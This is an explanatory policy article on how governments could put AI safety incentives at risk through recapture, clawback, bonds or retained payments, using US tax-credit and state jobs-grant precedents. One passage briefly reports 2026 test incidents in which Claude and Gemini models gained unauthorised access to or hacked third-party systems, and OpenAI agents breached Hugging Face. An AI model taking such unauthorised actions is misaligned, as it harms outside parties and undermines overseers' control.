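# Recapture and clawback of safety incentives after later failures

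## What does it mean to keep a safety incentive at risk?

A safety rebate is any government payment or tax reduction, such as a tax credit, grant or cash payment, that a firm receives for safety work or for a verified safety result. Keeping the rebate at risk means that the firm can later lose some or all of it if the safety that the money bought turns out to be missing. The at-risk period is the time during which the firm can lose the money, and vesting is the step-by-step release of the money from risk over that period.

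Tax authorities, grant agencies and public builders have worked this way for decades, but proposals to do the same for artificial intelligence are few and recent. The main argument for paying AI developers at all is that a firm that finds out how to make a model safer bears the whole cost up front, while its rivals share the benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on compulsory insurance for developers of the most capable models, argues that the market therefore probably supplies too little exploratory safety research and that public grants remain essential.

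### Paying early for something that shows late

Suppose that in January 2027 a government pays Firm A, an AI developer, a rebate of 100 million dollars after an evaluator confirms that one of the firm's models met a stated safety result. In July 2029, a serious incident involving that model occurs. The government may not have got what it paid for, or it may have, since a careful firm can be unlucky, a customer can misuse a sound model, and the incident may have nothing to do with the result that the evaluator checked. Attribution is the problem of deciding how far the incident is due to the work or result that the rebate paid for.

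The example is optimistic in assuming that an evaluator is available. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) lists evaluation methods and a supply of certified assessors among the things that do not exist yet.

A developer can also know of a failure before the public does. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the Institute for Law & AI, lists several failures from 2026 that companies later disclosed. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during testing, and Google revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during testing. Because these failures happened in testing, rather than years after a released model had passed an evaluation, they don't indicate how long Firm A's state should wait.

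The state also cannot watch the work itself. It sees only the evaluator's verdict and, perhaps, a later incident. For the most part, only Firm A knows how carefully it trained, tested and monitored the model. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard, and a simple calculation with made-up figures shows how an at-risk rebate addresses it.

Suppose that careful work leaves a 4 percent chance of a serious incident during the at-risk period, that careless work leaves 10 percent, and that the model passes the evaluation either way. If nothing can undo the payment, Firm A collects 100 million dollars in both cases and the rebate gives it no reason to take care. If an incident costs it the whole rebate, it expects to lose 4 million dollars when careful and 10 million when careless. The gap, 6 million, is the most that the threat can persuade it to spend on care. In general, care is worth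 its cost to the firm when

cost of care < (chance of an incident without care − chance with care) × amount at risk.

The threat of losing a 100 million dollar rebate gives a firm reason to spend at most 6 million dollars on extra care. Even that assumes that the state always hears of the incident, ties it to the right payment and collects. If the state does all of this only half the time, the figure falls to 3 million, and some firms could not repay at all. Putting the rebate at risk also gives careless firms slightly less reason to apply than careful ones. Before the cost of the care, the rebate is worth about 90 million dollars to a careless firm and 96 million to a careful one.

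### Four tools

Governments have four main tools for putting a rebate at risk. They differ in who holds the money until the result is known and in what event, called the trigger, moves it.

| Tool | Who holds the money in the meantime | What moves it | Firm A after July 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recapture: adding back to a firm's tax bill a credit that it received earlier | The firm, as tax it did not have to pay | The failure of a condition in the tax law | Its tax bill rises by some or all of the 100 million dollars |
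| Clawback: a duty to repay money already received, under a grant agreement, contract or pay rule | The firm, as cash | A breach or bad result that the agreement names | The agency demands repayment, and may have to sue |
| Performance bond: a third party's promise to pay a fixed maximum sum if the firm fails to perform | The firm, with a bank or insurer standing behind it | The state's claim that the firm failed to perform | The bank or insurer pays, up to the maximum, and normally then pursues Firm A |
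| Retained payment: part of the rebate held back until a later date or result | The state | The date or result, which releases the money | The state keeps whatever it has not yet released |

Under both recapture and clawback, the firm already has the money, so the state has to recover it. The two differ mainly in their legal basis. Recapture happens through the tax return, under statutory rules that apply to every taxpayer (US law, for instance, recaptures investment credits on a five-year schedule), while a clawback depends on the terms of one agency's agreement with the firm. With retained payment, the state holds back part of the money until the firm shows that it has earned it, and keeps that part during any dispute or delay. The firm has to wait or borrow to cover the gap. With a bond, the firm pays a fee, and the state depends on the solvency of the bank or insurer rather than that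 of the firm.

Unlike fines and damages, these tools rarely take much more than the rebate itself. Under them, Firm A would lose about $100 million even if an incident did $10 billion of harm, and a developer that never applied for a rebate would lose nothing.

The trigger is often the firm's own conduct. The CHIPS and Science Act, the US law that subsidises semiconductor plants, has a Technology Clawback that bars recipients from research or licensing with "foreign entities of concern". The AI Now Institute cites it in *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* as a strong example of an enforceable condition, because a company that breaks the rule may have to return up to the full amount of its federal money. Firm A's incident is an outcome, which is harder to use as a trigger because the state has to establish what happened and then connect it to something it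 paid for two and a half years earlier.

### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan

The fullest proposal to apply recapture to AI safety comes from two law professors, Mirit Eyal-Cohen (who also publishes as Mirit Eyal) and Yonathan Arbel. They circulated it in 2025 as *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, and the *SMU Law Review* published a version in 2026 as *Racing to Safety*. They argue that AI companies keep the rewards of powerful models while the public bears the gravest risks. They write that labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe.

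The 2025 draft has four parts: rewards for safety research, credits for people and businesses that buy safe AI products, escalating tax penalties, and public safety research funded by the penalties. Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron, reviewed the draft and described each part.

The research credit would reward spending that a company can document, such as staff training in secure design, alignment research (work on making systems behave as intended), testing against deliberate attacks, and research that makes a model's decisions understandable to people. The help could be an R&D credit, faster write-offs or a direct subsidy. The precedent is the Orphan Drug Tax Credit, which the US government uses to reward research on rare diseases that drug companies would otherwise neglect. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel concede that AI safety has no endpoint as clear as a drug's. They would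 start with broad categories of spending and refine them, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability work.

To the objection that rich AI companies do not need the money, Arbel (2026) replies in *Catalytic Regulation* that drug companies did not need it either, but the orphan drug credit changed how they spent their next dollar. His example is OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured and, by his account, gave the team 1 or 2 percent. He takes more seriously the objection that safety work is hard to tell from capability work, since scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. His article with Eyal-Cohen includes audit and attestation procedures to deal with this. He adds that a company would be irrational to build an elaborate scheme for diverting a modest subsidy. That reply seems weak, since a company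 could simply relabel work it would have done anyway.

Narotzki includes recapture among the penalties, so a company would lose tax benefits it had already received if its AI systems later "result in significant safety failures". Companies would also pay surcharges for preventable risks, such as deploying a system that does foreseeable harm to critical infrastructure. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel model both recapture and the surcharges on Pigouvian taxes, which charge a firm for the harm it does to others. The surcharges fit that model, but recapture fits it badly because the amount depends on how much the firm once claimed, not on the size of the harm. If two developers cause the same disaster, the one that spent more on safety and claimed more credits pays back more, which is an odd result for a safety incentive.

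The credit pays for research, but a product failure triggers recapture of the credit. A company could do honest research on interpreting models for three years, publish all of it, and then have an unrelated system fail. It is hard to say what the public would then be reclaiming. Firm A's case is simpler because the state paid for a result about the same model that later failed.

The proceeds would go to independent safety research and better safety benchmarks. The draft had four mechanisms, while the 2026 article has three, and its abstract combines recapture with this spending. It proposes funding public safety initiatives "by recapturing tax benefits from unsafe developers". This revenue would be erratic, since the fund would receive money only after something had gone wrong.

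Eyal-Cohen and Arbel admit several difficulties. There are no standard measures of safety, tax officials may lack the expertise to judge technical claims, companies will lobby for weak standards and look for loopholes, and developers could move to countries with laxer rules. A machine-generated summary of the draft, on Arbel's page for *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), gives a partial answer: the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, would build on its experience with R&D claims, demand detailed safety documentation and use industry benchmarks as they emerge. Those methods are better suited to checking how a company spent its money than to deciding, after an accident, whether the accident counts.

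Neither the published abstract nor Narotzki's review gives a length for the at-risk period, a test of when a safety failure is "significant", or a standard of proof for linking the failure to the subsidised work. Any one of these missing rules could decide Firm A's case. Firm A would keep everything under a two-year at-risk period, but might not under a five-year one. The definition of an incident matters as much, because a narrow one can exclude a great deal. For example, the Institute for Law & AI, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, doubts that even the 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a "serious" incident under EU law.

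Eyal returned to the subject in January 2026 with *Taxation as Public Hedging*. According to Harpaz's (2026) review in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, Eyal argues that tax incentives make the public an involuntary insurer of private risks, and that no current innovation incentive protects the public against the harm that subsidised firms may do. Her remedies include clawback provisions and pooled funds. An appendix contains a model "Innovation Incentives ESG Accountability and Recapture Act of 2026", drafted by a scholar rather than a legislator, which would tie incentives to a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance and recapture them if it falls short. ESG scores look like a poor trigger for recapturing AI safety incentives, since a company could do well on emissions and board practice and still release a dangerous model.

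### A credit without recapture

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a simpler scheme: a 25 percent tax credit for qualifying research in eight areas, including security, alignment, data privacy and human-AI collaboration. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings (with redactions for security), and maintain a public policy covering areas such as risk assessment, incident response and human oversight. The Treasury and the IRS would administer the credit, which would expire after ten years. According to Axios, the group sought to persuade Republicans to include it in the budget reconciliation package.

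Iskandar Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of an imaginary developer, Matrix, that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel takes a quarter of that spending, $10 million, and calls it the tax-exempt portion of Matrix's income. This confuses a tax credit with an income exemption. A $10 million credit would cut the tax bill by $10 million, while exempting $10 million of income from the 21 percent federal corporate tax would cut it by $2.1 million. The example also applies the 25 percent rate to all $40 million. If that is intended, a developer that spent $39 million the year before would receive $10 million for $1 million of new spending.

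Neither document contains a recapture or clawback rule. The conditions determine who may claim the credit in a given year and don't affect credits from earlier years. If Firm A had received its 100 million dollars as a credit on 400 million of research, it would keep all of that money after the July 2029 incident under the proposal as it stands. Haykel suggests in a footnote that the credit could be refundable for developers operating at a loss, meaning that the government would pay them in cash when the credit exceeds the tax they owe. That would give public cash to the firms least able to return it. The publication rule offers some protection, because outsiders can read the research and judge its worth without waiting for an accident.

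### Bills and laws

As of September 2026, no known US bill or law attaches a repayment condition to an AI safety incentive. This finding is tentative, and weaker still for American states and for other countries. Several bills come close in different ways. The *AI Workforce Training Act*, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in February 2026, would give employers a tax credit for 30 percent of the cost of AI training, up to 2,500 dollars per employee a year, according to FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*. That credit rewards skills training rather than safety. Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden have proposed to deny some AI data centres full expensing, the immediate deduction of the whole cost of equipment. As the Tax Foundation describes the two proposals, neither depends on a safety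 failure.

The *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*, which a senator introduced in July, aims to improve the tracking and processing of AI security and safety incidents, according to the bill tracker of the physics organisation AIP. The stated purpose does not mention incentives, but a recapture rule would need a record of such incidents.

The larger negotiation in the Senate is about duties for AI developers. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reported in September that senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Such a law would make developers responsible for safety without giving them anything in return, so there would be no rebate to take back. President Trump suggested the same week that he would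 not sign new rules for AI. Arbel's main political argument for tax credits rests on such resistance, since credits don't require any company to accept a restriction. Credits that the state can take back would require somewhat more of companies.

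## How does tax credit recapture work?

US recapture rules for tax credits vary widely. The owner of a restored historic building faces recapture for five years, and the amount at risk shrinks each year. A chip maker can still lose its entire credit in the ninth year.

Recapture is for cases in which the result was genuine when the evaluator checked it and the failure came later. A case in which the firm was never entitled to the credit is easier to handle, because the IRS can disallow the credit without any recapture rule. For some credits that the government pays in cash, the IRS also adds 20 percent of the excess unless the firm had reasonable cause for the error. In an example from the federal regulations, which CustomsMobile reprints, a taxpayer that took $100,000 when it was entitled to $60,000 owes the $40,000 excess plus $8,000, or $48,000 in total. The state could use a similar rule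 if Firm A had rigged its evaluation in January 2027.

### The five-year schedule

An investment credit covers part of what a firm spends on certain kinds of property, such as a power plant, a semiconductor factory or the restoration of a historic building. The general recapture rule for these credits is in section 50 of the U.S. tax code, *Other special rules*. If the property stops qualifying within five years of entering service, the firm's tax for that year rises by a percentage of the total tax the credit saved it in earlier years.

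| Time since the property entered service | Share recaptured | Firm A's bill on a fully used $100 million credit |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 100% | $100 million |
| 1 to 2 years | 80% | $80 million |
| 2 to 3 years | 60% | $60 million |
| 3 to 4 years | 40% | $40 million |
| 4 to 5 years | 20% | $20 million |
| 5 years or more | 0% | Nothing |

Firm A's incident came 30 months after its payment, in the third year, so it would return $60 million and keep $40 million. (This applies the schedule by analogy, counting from the day of payment.)

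The credit vests in steps rather than day by day, so a few weeks can change how much Firm A owes. It would owe $80 million for a failure in late December 2028 but $60 million for one three weeks later. An AI failure is harder to date than a building sale, which is recorded on a deed, because it may have begun months before anyone noticed it. The date the tax agency accepted could change Firm A's bill by $20 million.

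The section 50 formula includes no interest. Firm A would have had the use of the $60 million for two and a half years, which at 5 percent a year is worth about $7.5 million, so even a firm that fails ends up slightly better off than one that never claimed the credit. However, the Code does not count the recapture increase as tax when determining how much of its other credits a firm may use, so credits saved from other projects do little to offset it.

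The simplest trigger for recapture is selling the property. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 4255* (2025), the form taxpayers use to calculate recapture, list many more. A firm may have to return credit if it changes the use of the property, uses it less for business, or returns leased property to the lessor. A partner may also have to return credit if their share in the business falls by more than a third. Some energy projects earn a larger credit because their owners pay locally prevailing wages, and an owner who underpays workers on repairs in the first five years can lose the increase. This rule is a useful model for safety incentives because the owner risks losing only the part of the credit earned by meeting the wage condition.

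The trigger most like Firm A's case is in the credit for restoring historic buildings. According to the IRS's *Rehabilitation Credit*, a guidance sheet last revised in 2023, recapture applies if the National Park Service removes the building from the National Register of Historic Places within five years. The Park Service might do this because the owner altered the facade or built an addition that overshadows the original. Recapture follows from an expert outside body's decision that the building has lost the quality the public paid for, so the IRS does not have to judge architecture.

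Under the same guidance, an owner owes recapture even if a hurricane or an earthquake destroys the building within five years. An owner who repairs partial damage and puts the building back into service owes nothing. The low-income housing credit is more lenient, since an owner whose building burns down avoids recapture by replacing it within a reasonable time. Congress has evidently never adopted one rule on whether a firm should lose a credit for something it could not prevent.

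The exceptions to section 50 mostly concern changes of ownership. Recapture does not apply to transfers at death or in a divorce, or to certain tax-free mergers and reorganisations. It also does not apply when a business merely changes its legal form, as long as the business keeps the property and the taxpayer keeps a substantial interest. Only the business exceptions could matter to an AI developer. If a larger company absorbed Firm A in a merger of the right kind, the merger itself would not trigger recapture.

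### Credits that the firm has not used, or has sold

So far Firm A has used its whole credit, but many firms owe too little tax to do that. They keep the unused part as a credit carryforward to set against tax in later years. If the credit is recaptured, under the IRS instructions the firm reduces any remaining carryforward by the same percentage that applies to the used part.

The guidance on historic buildings applies the same arithmetic to a credit that still has instalments to come. A company spends $200,000 on a building and earns a $40,000 credit, which it takes in five yearly shares of $8,000. It sells the building two years and two weeks after putting it into service, having taken two shares. The recapture rate is 60 percent, but it would have been 80 percent if the company had sold three weeks earlier. The company pays back $9,600 of the $16,000 it has used, and each of the three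 remaining shares falls to $3,200.

Now suppose Firm A has used $40 million of its $100 million credit and carries the rest forward. It pays $24 million in cash and loses $36 million of carryforward. The total is still $60 million, but less than half of it is cash. If Firm A had used none of the credit, as may be the case for an AI developer without profits, it would pay no cash.

The law lets the owners of certain energy projects sell their tax credits to other taxpayers. Under the Form 4255 instructions, if the project later fails a condition, the seller must tell the buyer, who calculates and pays the recapture. The buyer then reports the amount to the seller so that the seller can adjust its own accounts for the property. The seller pays recapture only on any part of the credit it kept. If the credit was too large from the start, the buyer owes the excess, plus 20 percent of the excess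 unless it can show reasonable cause.

If Firm A had sold $70 million of its credit to a bank and kept $30 million, the July 2029 incident would cost the bank $42 million and Firm A $18 million. This helps the state because the bank can pay, but it weakens the safety incentive because Firm A, which decides how carefully to test the model, has $18 million at stake instead of $60 million. A sensible buyer would ask Firm A to promise compensation or buy insurance, and either would restore some of that incentive. But that depends on a private contract, and on Firm A still having money when the buyer claims compensation.

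### Ten-year rules: chip factories and foreign control

The credit for semiconductor factories has its own recapture rule on top of the five-year schedule. If, within ten years after a subsidised factory enters service, the company makes a significant deal that materially expands its chip-making capacity in China or another "foreign country of concern", it must repay the full credit, regardless of the year. Deals that mainly expand capacity for older types of chip (legacy semiconductors) are exempt. This rule is separate from the Technology Clawback, which applies to grants under the same 2022 law.

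Under the U.S. Code, a company avoids recapture if it satisfies the Treasury that it stopped or abandoned the deal within 45 days of receiving the government's notice. Because the 45 days start with the notice rather than the deal, a company that signed something doubtful can wait to see whether the government objects. This is lenient, but it suits the rule's aim of keeping the factories from being built. Unlike an expansion, which does little harm if cancelled, a safety incident cannot be undone.

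Companies that owe no tax can also benefit from the credit. A statute excerpted on GovInfo, the US government's publishing site, allows a company to treat the credit as a payment against its tax, which can produce a refund. The government may therefore pay cash to a company that must keep a commitment for ten years.

Congress copied the ten-year design in July 2025 in *Public Law 119–21* (2025), a large tax and spending law that also added restrictions on foreign involvement. According to the legal blog Climate Solutions Law, one of the law's amendments to section 50 requires a firm to return the full clean electricity investment credit if, within ten years of the project entering service, it makes payments to certain foreign entities that have effective control over the project. The rule covers credits for tax years that begin more than two years after the law passed, which for most companies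 means 2028 onwards. The law firm Bracewell (2026) also gives the period as ten years. An edition of the U.S. Code that runs through Public Law 119–99 lists no further change to section 50 in 2026.

Defining a recapture trigger can take a lot of drafting. Congress took more than two pages to define "effective control", and that definition applies only until the Treasury issues guidance. A foreign contractor has effective control if, for example, it has an unrestricted right to set how much electricity a plant generates, to choose who may buy the output, or to keep the owner's staff away from data critical to production. A technology licence also counts if it requires royalties beyond the tenth year or leaves the licensee without the know-how to produce alone. The Treasury must still write rules against evasion. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's proposal would need a similarly detailed definition of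 "significant safety failures".

### Clean electricity and hydrogen: credits that depend on a measured result

The best examples of recapture based on how well the subsidised plant works are two energy credits for which recapture depends on emissions. Neither ten-year rule takes the plant's performance into account.

The clean electricity investment credit rewards plants that emit no greenhouse gases on balance. The owner may have to return all or part of it if, during the first five years, the plant's emissions rate exceeds 10 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (a common scale for different greenhouse gases) per kilowatt-hour. The standard for keeping the credit is therefore looser than the standard for getting it. This margin keeps small measurement errors from costing an owner a large sum and spares the IRS disputes over them. An AI rule could include a similar margin by paying only for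 a high test score and recapturing the money only if a later score falls well below it.

The hydrogen rule goes further. A company that builds a clean hydrogen plant can elect to take an investment credit whose size depends on how cleanly the plant is supposed to run, in tiers. According to the IRS, one of three events in a given year starts recapture:

- the plant's actual emissions only support a lower tier than the one the company claimed;
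- emissions exceed 4 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilogram of hydrogen;
- the company has no annual verification report by the deadline for its tax return, including extensions.

When a credit is recaptured, the company owes 20 percent of the difference between the credit it received and the credit its actual performance would have earned. The most it can owe is 20 percent of each year's credit.

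If Firm A's $100 million followed the hydrogen rule, and an evaluator's report for 2029 showed a model good enough for only half the rebate, Firm A would owe 20 percent of $50 million, or $10 million. If the 2030 report showed that the model was back at its original standard, Firm A would owe nothing for 2030. Under the section 50 schedule, a firm that fails in the third year owes the share for that year and all later years at once, and it cannot earn any of it back. The hydrogen rule gives the firm a reason to repair the model, but it also makes the penalty for a first failure small.

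The company must prove every year that its plant was clean, so the IRS doesn't need to prove that it was dirty. A missing report counts as a failure and triggers recapture. This shifts the burden of finding out from the state to the company, which holds the information, and removes the temptation to avoid looking.

The 2025 law moved the cut-off date for new projects under the hydrogen production credit from the start of 2033 to the start of 2028. That limits how many plants can come under this rule, so there may never be much experience to learn from.

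### Carbon storage

The credit for storing carbon, section 45Q of the tax code, raises nearly all of Firm A's problems in a physical form. The government pays a company for each metric ton of carbon dioxide it captures and stores underground. The benefit exists only if the gas stays there, but a leak may come years after the payment, several companies may share one storage site, and an earthquake may be to blame. Congress left these problems to the Treasury, directing it in a single provision to write rules for recapturing the credit. The Treasury and the IRS proposed rules in June 2020 and published the final version, with the arguments on each side, in the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2021). In August 2026, the online federal rulebook still referred to the full set of 45Q regulations (eCFR, *Definitions for Purposes of §§ 1.45Q-1 through 1.45Q-5*).

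A leak exists for tax purposes when the taxpayer, the site operator or a regulator determines that stored gas has escaped into the atmosphere. When commenters asked about gas that moves out of its intended rock layer but stays underground, the IRS deferred to the two monitoring standards that storage sites must already follow, one from the Environmental Protection Agency and one from an international standards body. A company that deliberately removes stored gas also triggers recapture, unless it had used the gas to force oil out of a field and puts it back into the same field.

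For each project, the company subtracts the leaked amount from the amount it stored that year, and it repays earlier credits only if the leaked amount is larger. If it stores 1 million tons in 2025 and 300,000 tons leak, it receives credit for 700,000 tons and keeps its earlier credits. If 1.4 million tons leak, it receives no credit for 2025 and must repay the credits on 400,000 tons from earlier years.

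The IRS takes back credits from the most recent year first, treating the last gas injected as the first to escape. The 400,000 tons count against 2024, then against 2023 if 2024's total is too small, and so on. Some convention is necessary because nobody can tell which year's carbon dioxide escaped from a reservoir. A commenter proposed dividing each leak among the years in which the company had injected gas, but the IRS kept last-in-first-out because it is easier to administer and because gas is most likely to escape soon after injection. At the time, the rule also meant that the company repaid its most generous credits first, since the amount per ton was rising every year towards $50 in 2026.

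**Who pays when companies share a site.** If gas from several unrelated capture plants went into the same reservoir, the IRS divides the repayment in proportion to the amount captured at each. A company that supplied 60 percent of the gas repays 60 percent of the recaptured credits. The same rule applies when several taxpayers have claimed credits on the gas that leaked. The IRS does not consider whose gas escaped or who was careless, so a company may have to pay for a neighbour's mistake, but the shares can always be set without a trial.

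Recapture depends on leaks being reported. The company claiming the credit often pays another company to handle storage, so the rules require their contract to make the storage company report any leak promptly, including its location, its size and the value of the credits affected.

A company keeps its credits if a leak resulted from something unrelated to the selection, operation or maintenance of the storage site. The IRS gives volcanic activity and a terrorist attack as examples. Commenters asked it to add floods, pandemics, civil disturbances and government actions, and one wanted to exempt everything outside the taxpayer's control. The IRS declined to lengthen the list but explained that its examples were only illustrations, so other causes that meet the test are also exempt.

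It also refused to exempt sites that hold a federal permit for long-term carbon storage, even if the holder has met every permit condition. The credit was for keeping the gas underground, and meeting the permit conditions doesn't show that the gas stayed there.

*Consortium Focuses on Recapture Issues in Sequestration Credit Regs* (2020), a comment letter published by Tax Notes, argued that no cause of a leak should be exempt from recapture. Its reasons were that companies choose where to store carbon, so they can avoid volcanoes and fault lines, share the risk by contract or buy insurance, and that escaped carbon harms the public whatever released it. The letter is right that insurance could cover the risk, and the IRS mentioned recapture insurance in its proposal. Still, recapturing a credit after a terrorist attack can make operators more careful only about where they build and how well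 they guard the site.

The final rules shortened the recapture period from the proposed five years to three, on the grounds that the risk of a leak is highest around the time of injection and then declines, and that a shorter period lowers companies' compliance costs. The proposed rules would have let the IRS recapture credits from the five years before a leak. A company would have remained subject to recapture for five years after the last year in which it claimed a credit, or until monitoring of the site ended, if that came sooner. Some commenters supported five years because investment credits already use that period. Many more wanted three years or even one, arguing that three years matches the usual time limit for an IRS audit and that a shorter period would make the credits easier to finance. One said that injected carbon dioxide becomes stable in less than three years. Others cited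 a 2005 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which found that well-chosen and well-managed reservoirs would very likely retain more than 99 percent of their carbon dioxide for a century.

The letter in Tax Notes had instead proposed a 99-year recapture period, with the share at risk shrinking steadily. In its example, a company stores a million tons in 2026, receives $50 million, and keeps the money even though all of the stored gas leaks out in 2032. According to the letter, the five-year rule makes more sense for wind and solar power, because the emissions a wind farm avoids in its first five years stay avoided even if it closes in its sixth, while a storage site that empties in its sixth year has only delayed the emissions.

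The last-in-first-out rule widens the gap. The letter cites an example from the law firm Skadden in which a company stores a million tons in each of six years and all of it escapes in the seventh. At $50 a ton, the company has received $300 million in credits. It repays $250 million if recapture reaches back five years, but only $150 million if it reaches back three. If the IRS is right that old gas rarely leaks, such cases will be very rare. When that prediction is wrong, though, the rule lets companies keep credits for gas that escaped, and these are the cases where the public loses most.

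A commenter suggested that a company should be able to make up for a leak by storing extra carbon without claiming credit for it, which would leave the atmosphere no worse off and arguably better. The IRS refused on deterrence grounds, because a chance to cure would greatly weaken the consequences of letting gas escape. The 45-day rule for chip factories, by contrast, does allow a cure.

The final rules also treat unused credits differently from section 50. A leak increases the company's tax in the year when it occurs and is reported, but doesn't change its carryforwards. To stop companies from waiting out the three-year recapture period while holding unused credits, the period starts from the last year in which the company claimed a credit or could have claimed one that it chose to carry forward.

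Companies can also earn the credit by turning captured carbon into products, such as fuels or building materials. Some of these products release the carbon again when people use them, but the IRS does not recapture the credit. Instead, it accounts for expected releases in advance. The company submits an analysis of emissions over the product's whole life, which an independent third party must perform or verify. The Department of Energy reviews the analysis, and the IRS must approve it before the company can claim the credit. The credit covers either the carbon captured or the reduction that the analysis supports, whichever is smaller. This approach makes recapture unnecessary when later releases are predictable.

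Recapture for leaks can work only at sites with a monitoring plan that somebody has checked. The Tax Notes letter quotes a 2020 finding by the Treasury's inspector general on ten taxpayers that had claimed 45Q credits over the previous decade. They received about $894 million, or 87 percent of the credits, in years when they had no monitoring plan approved by the EPA. The final recapture rules did not yet exist at that time.

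### Where AI differs

Most of these rules depend on a physical asset or a measured quantity, such as whether a building is still standing and in use or how many tons or grams a meter records. The safety of an AI model is neither a physical asset nor something a meter can record. The table shows roughly what each approach would mean for Firm A's $100 million in 2029, and what the state would need to know before using it.

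| Rule applied to Firm A | What the state would have to establish | Firm A's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Section 50 schedule | The model stopped qualifying in its third year | $60 million |
| Chip-factory rule | Firm A did something that the law had barred | $100 million, unless it reversed the act within 45 days of notice |
| Hydrogen rule | The model fell below its tier in 2029, or no report arrived on time | Up to $20 million, and again for each later year of failure |
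| Carbon storage rule | How much of the safety that the state paid for has gone | A matching share, up to $100 million |

Under section 50, the owner loses an investment credit when the property goes out of use, which makes sense for a factory. If an AI rule copied section 50 word for word, a developer that withdrew its model after discovering a dangerous flaw would owe recapture for acting responsibly. Developers also replace models often, so the version that the evaluator passed in January 2027 might be gone well before July 2029. The rule would have to exempt retirement from recapture and track the safety result from one version to the next, or else state that it covers only one version.

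The carbon storage rule has the opposite problem. Its methods for netting, ordering years and sharing proportionally all rely on counting tons, and safety has no such unit. If Firm A's model helps someone attack a hospital, the firm's good behaviour that year can't be subtracted from the harm, and there is no obvious way to calculate that 40 percent of the 2027 result was lost. The exemption for outside causes would also be hard to apply. If hackers stole the model and misused it, Firm A would call that an attack, and the state could argue that guarding the model was part of operating it.

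The rules for historic buildings and hydrogen plants look more promising, because in both cases someone other than the tax agency judges whether the subsidised asset still qualifies. A state could require Firm A to have the model re-evaluated every year, and recapture a fifth of the rebate for any year in which the model failed or Firm A produced no report. The tax agency would only need to read the result. But a yearly evaluation can miss the flaw that later causes an incident, so Firm A might pass every year and still do serious harm. And if Firm A could not find a qualified evaluator, it would have to repay $20 million for that year because of a shortage it did not cause.

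## Do governments get their money back from grants?

Governments sometimes get their money back, but seldom in full. Most of the evidence comes from deals in which American states pay companies to create or keep jobs. Many of these payments are tax credits rather than cash, but recovering the money is still a clawback because it depends on the agreement each company signs with the state and on the officials who manage it.

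### How a clawback works

From the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, some American cities and states sued companies that had taken subsidies and then moved the jobs elsewhere. General Motors faced such disputes in Michigan and Ohio. Governments responded by writing repayment terms into subsidy agreements, according to *Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers* (Mattera, Cafcas and colleagues, 2012), a study of 238 state programmes by Good Jobs First, which campaigns for stricter terms.

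A clawback needs a promise that somebody can check. In a jobs deal, the company promises a number of jobs and often a total payroll, and the agreement may accept slightly less. Georgia required companies to deliver at least 80 percent of the promised jobs, according to the Associated Press' *Companies receive incentives, fail to deliver jobs*. Seven of 22 loan agreements covered by the Ohio Attorney General's *2020 Economic Development Accountability Report* (2020) required only 90 percent. Of 55 Ohio job credits that reached their deadline in 2024, 36 fell short of the full target for jobs or pay, but nine of those would have passed under an 80 percent threshold for both.

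The agreement also needs a measuring date. Ohio uses a "closeout year", which the Ohio Attorney General (2015) defines as the calendar year by which the company must meet its target. The company's final annual report then shows whether it did. Unless the agreement also sets a later date, a company that lays people off a year afterwards has still kept its promise. If Firm A's grant had a closeout year of 2028, the July 2029 incident would not affect whether it had met its target.

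How much a company owes if it misses its target depends on the repayment rule. Suppose a company receives $1 million for 100 jobs and creates 80. Under full repayment it owes $1 million, and under proportional repayment $200,000. Full repayment gives the company a strong reason to create the hundredth job, but little reason to create the eightieth once the hundredth is out of reach. Safety can't be counted the way jobs can, so a proportional rule for Firm A would probably have to count time instead. If the rebate vested evenly over five years, an incident after 30 months would require Firm A to repay the unvested half, or $50 million.

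Most agreements also allow some leniency. The state may give the company more time to fix the failure, as Ohio did when it moved the drug company Sarepta's closeout year from 2023 to 2026. An official or board may also be able to waive repayment. Mattera and colleagues found that 178 of the 238 programmes had some kind of penalty, but in 84 of these the penalty was discretionary or subject to exceptions. Another 41 programmes paid companies only after they had met the requirements. The remaining 19 had little or no way to act against a company that didn't meet them.

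Recapture starts with the company's own tax return, but recovering a grant after a company breaches its agreement usually depends on an agency discovering the breach, deciding to act, sending a demand and, if necessary, suing. Under the Ohio law reprinted by FindLaw, the state auditor must report companies that miss their targets to the attorney general, who "may pursue" them.

### What happens when companies miss their targets

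Nobody knows how much American states recover overall. Mattera and colleagues asked the agencies for enforcement data, but many claimed to have none or would not share it. As of 2012, only 14 of the 238 programmes published the names of the companies they had penalised and the amounts. Secrecy remains a problem. One Tennessee programme gave about $758 million to some 570 companies over eight years. The state told The Center Square, a news service, that it had tried to claw money back dozens of times, but it did not provide the sums it had recovered.

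Ohio has a much better public record, because a 2021 law requires the state auditor to review economic development awards every year. The Ohio Auditor of State's *Ohio Department of Development Economic Development Awards* (2025) revisited 92 job creation credits with closeout years from 2021 to 2023. All of them had missed a target or lacked proper documents. The department had responded as follows:

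| What the department did | Number of credits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Cut the rate of the credit, in some cases shortening it too | 23 |
| Accepted the result as "substantial compliance" | 17 |
| Shortened the credit | 7 |
| Found that an annual report, usually from another year, showed compliance | 6 |
| Ended the credit and clawed back money | 5 |
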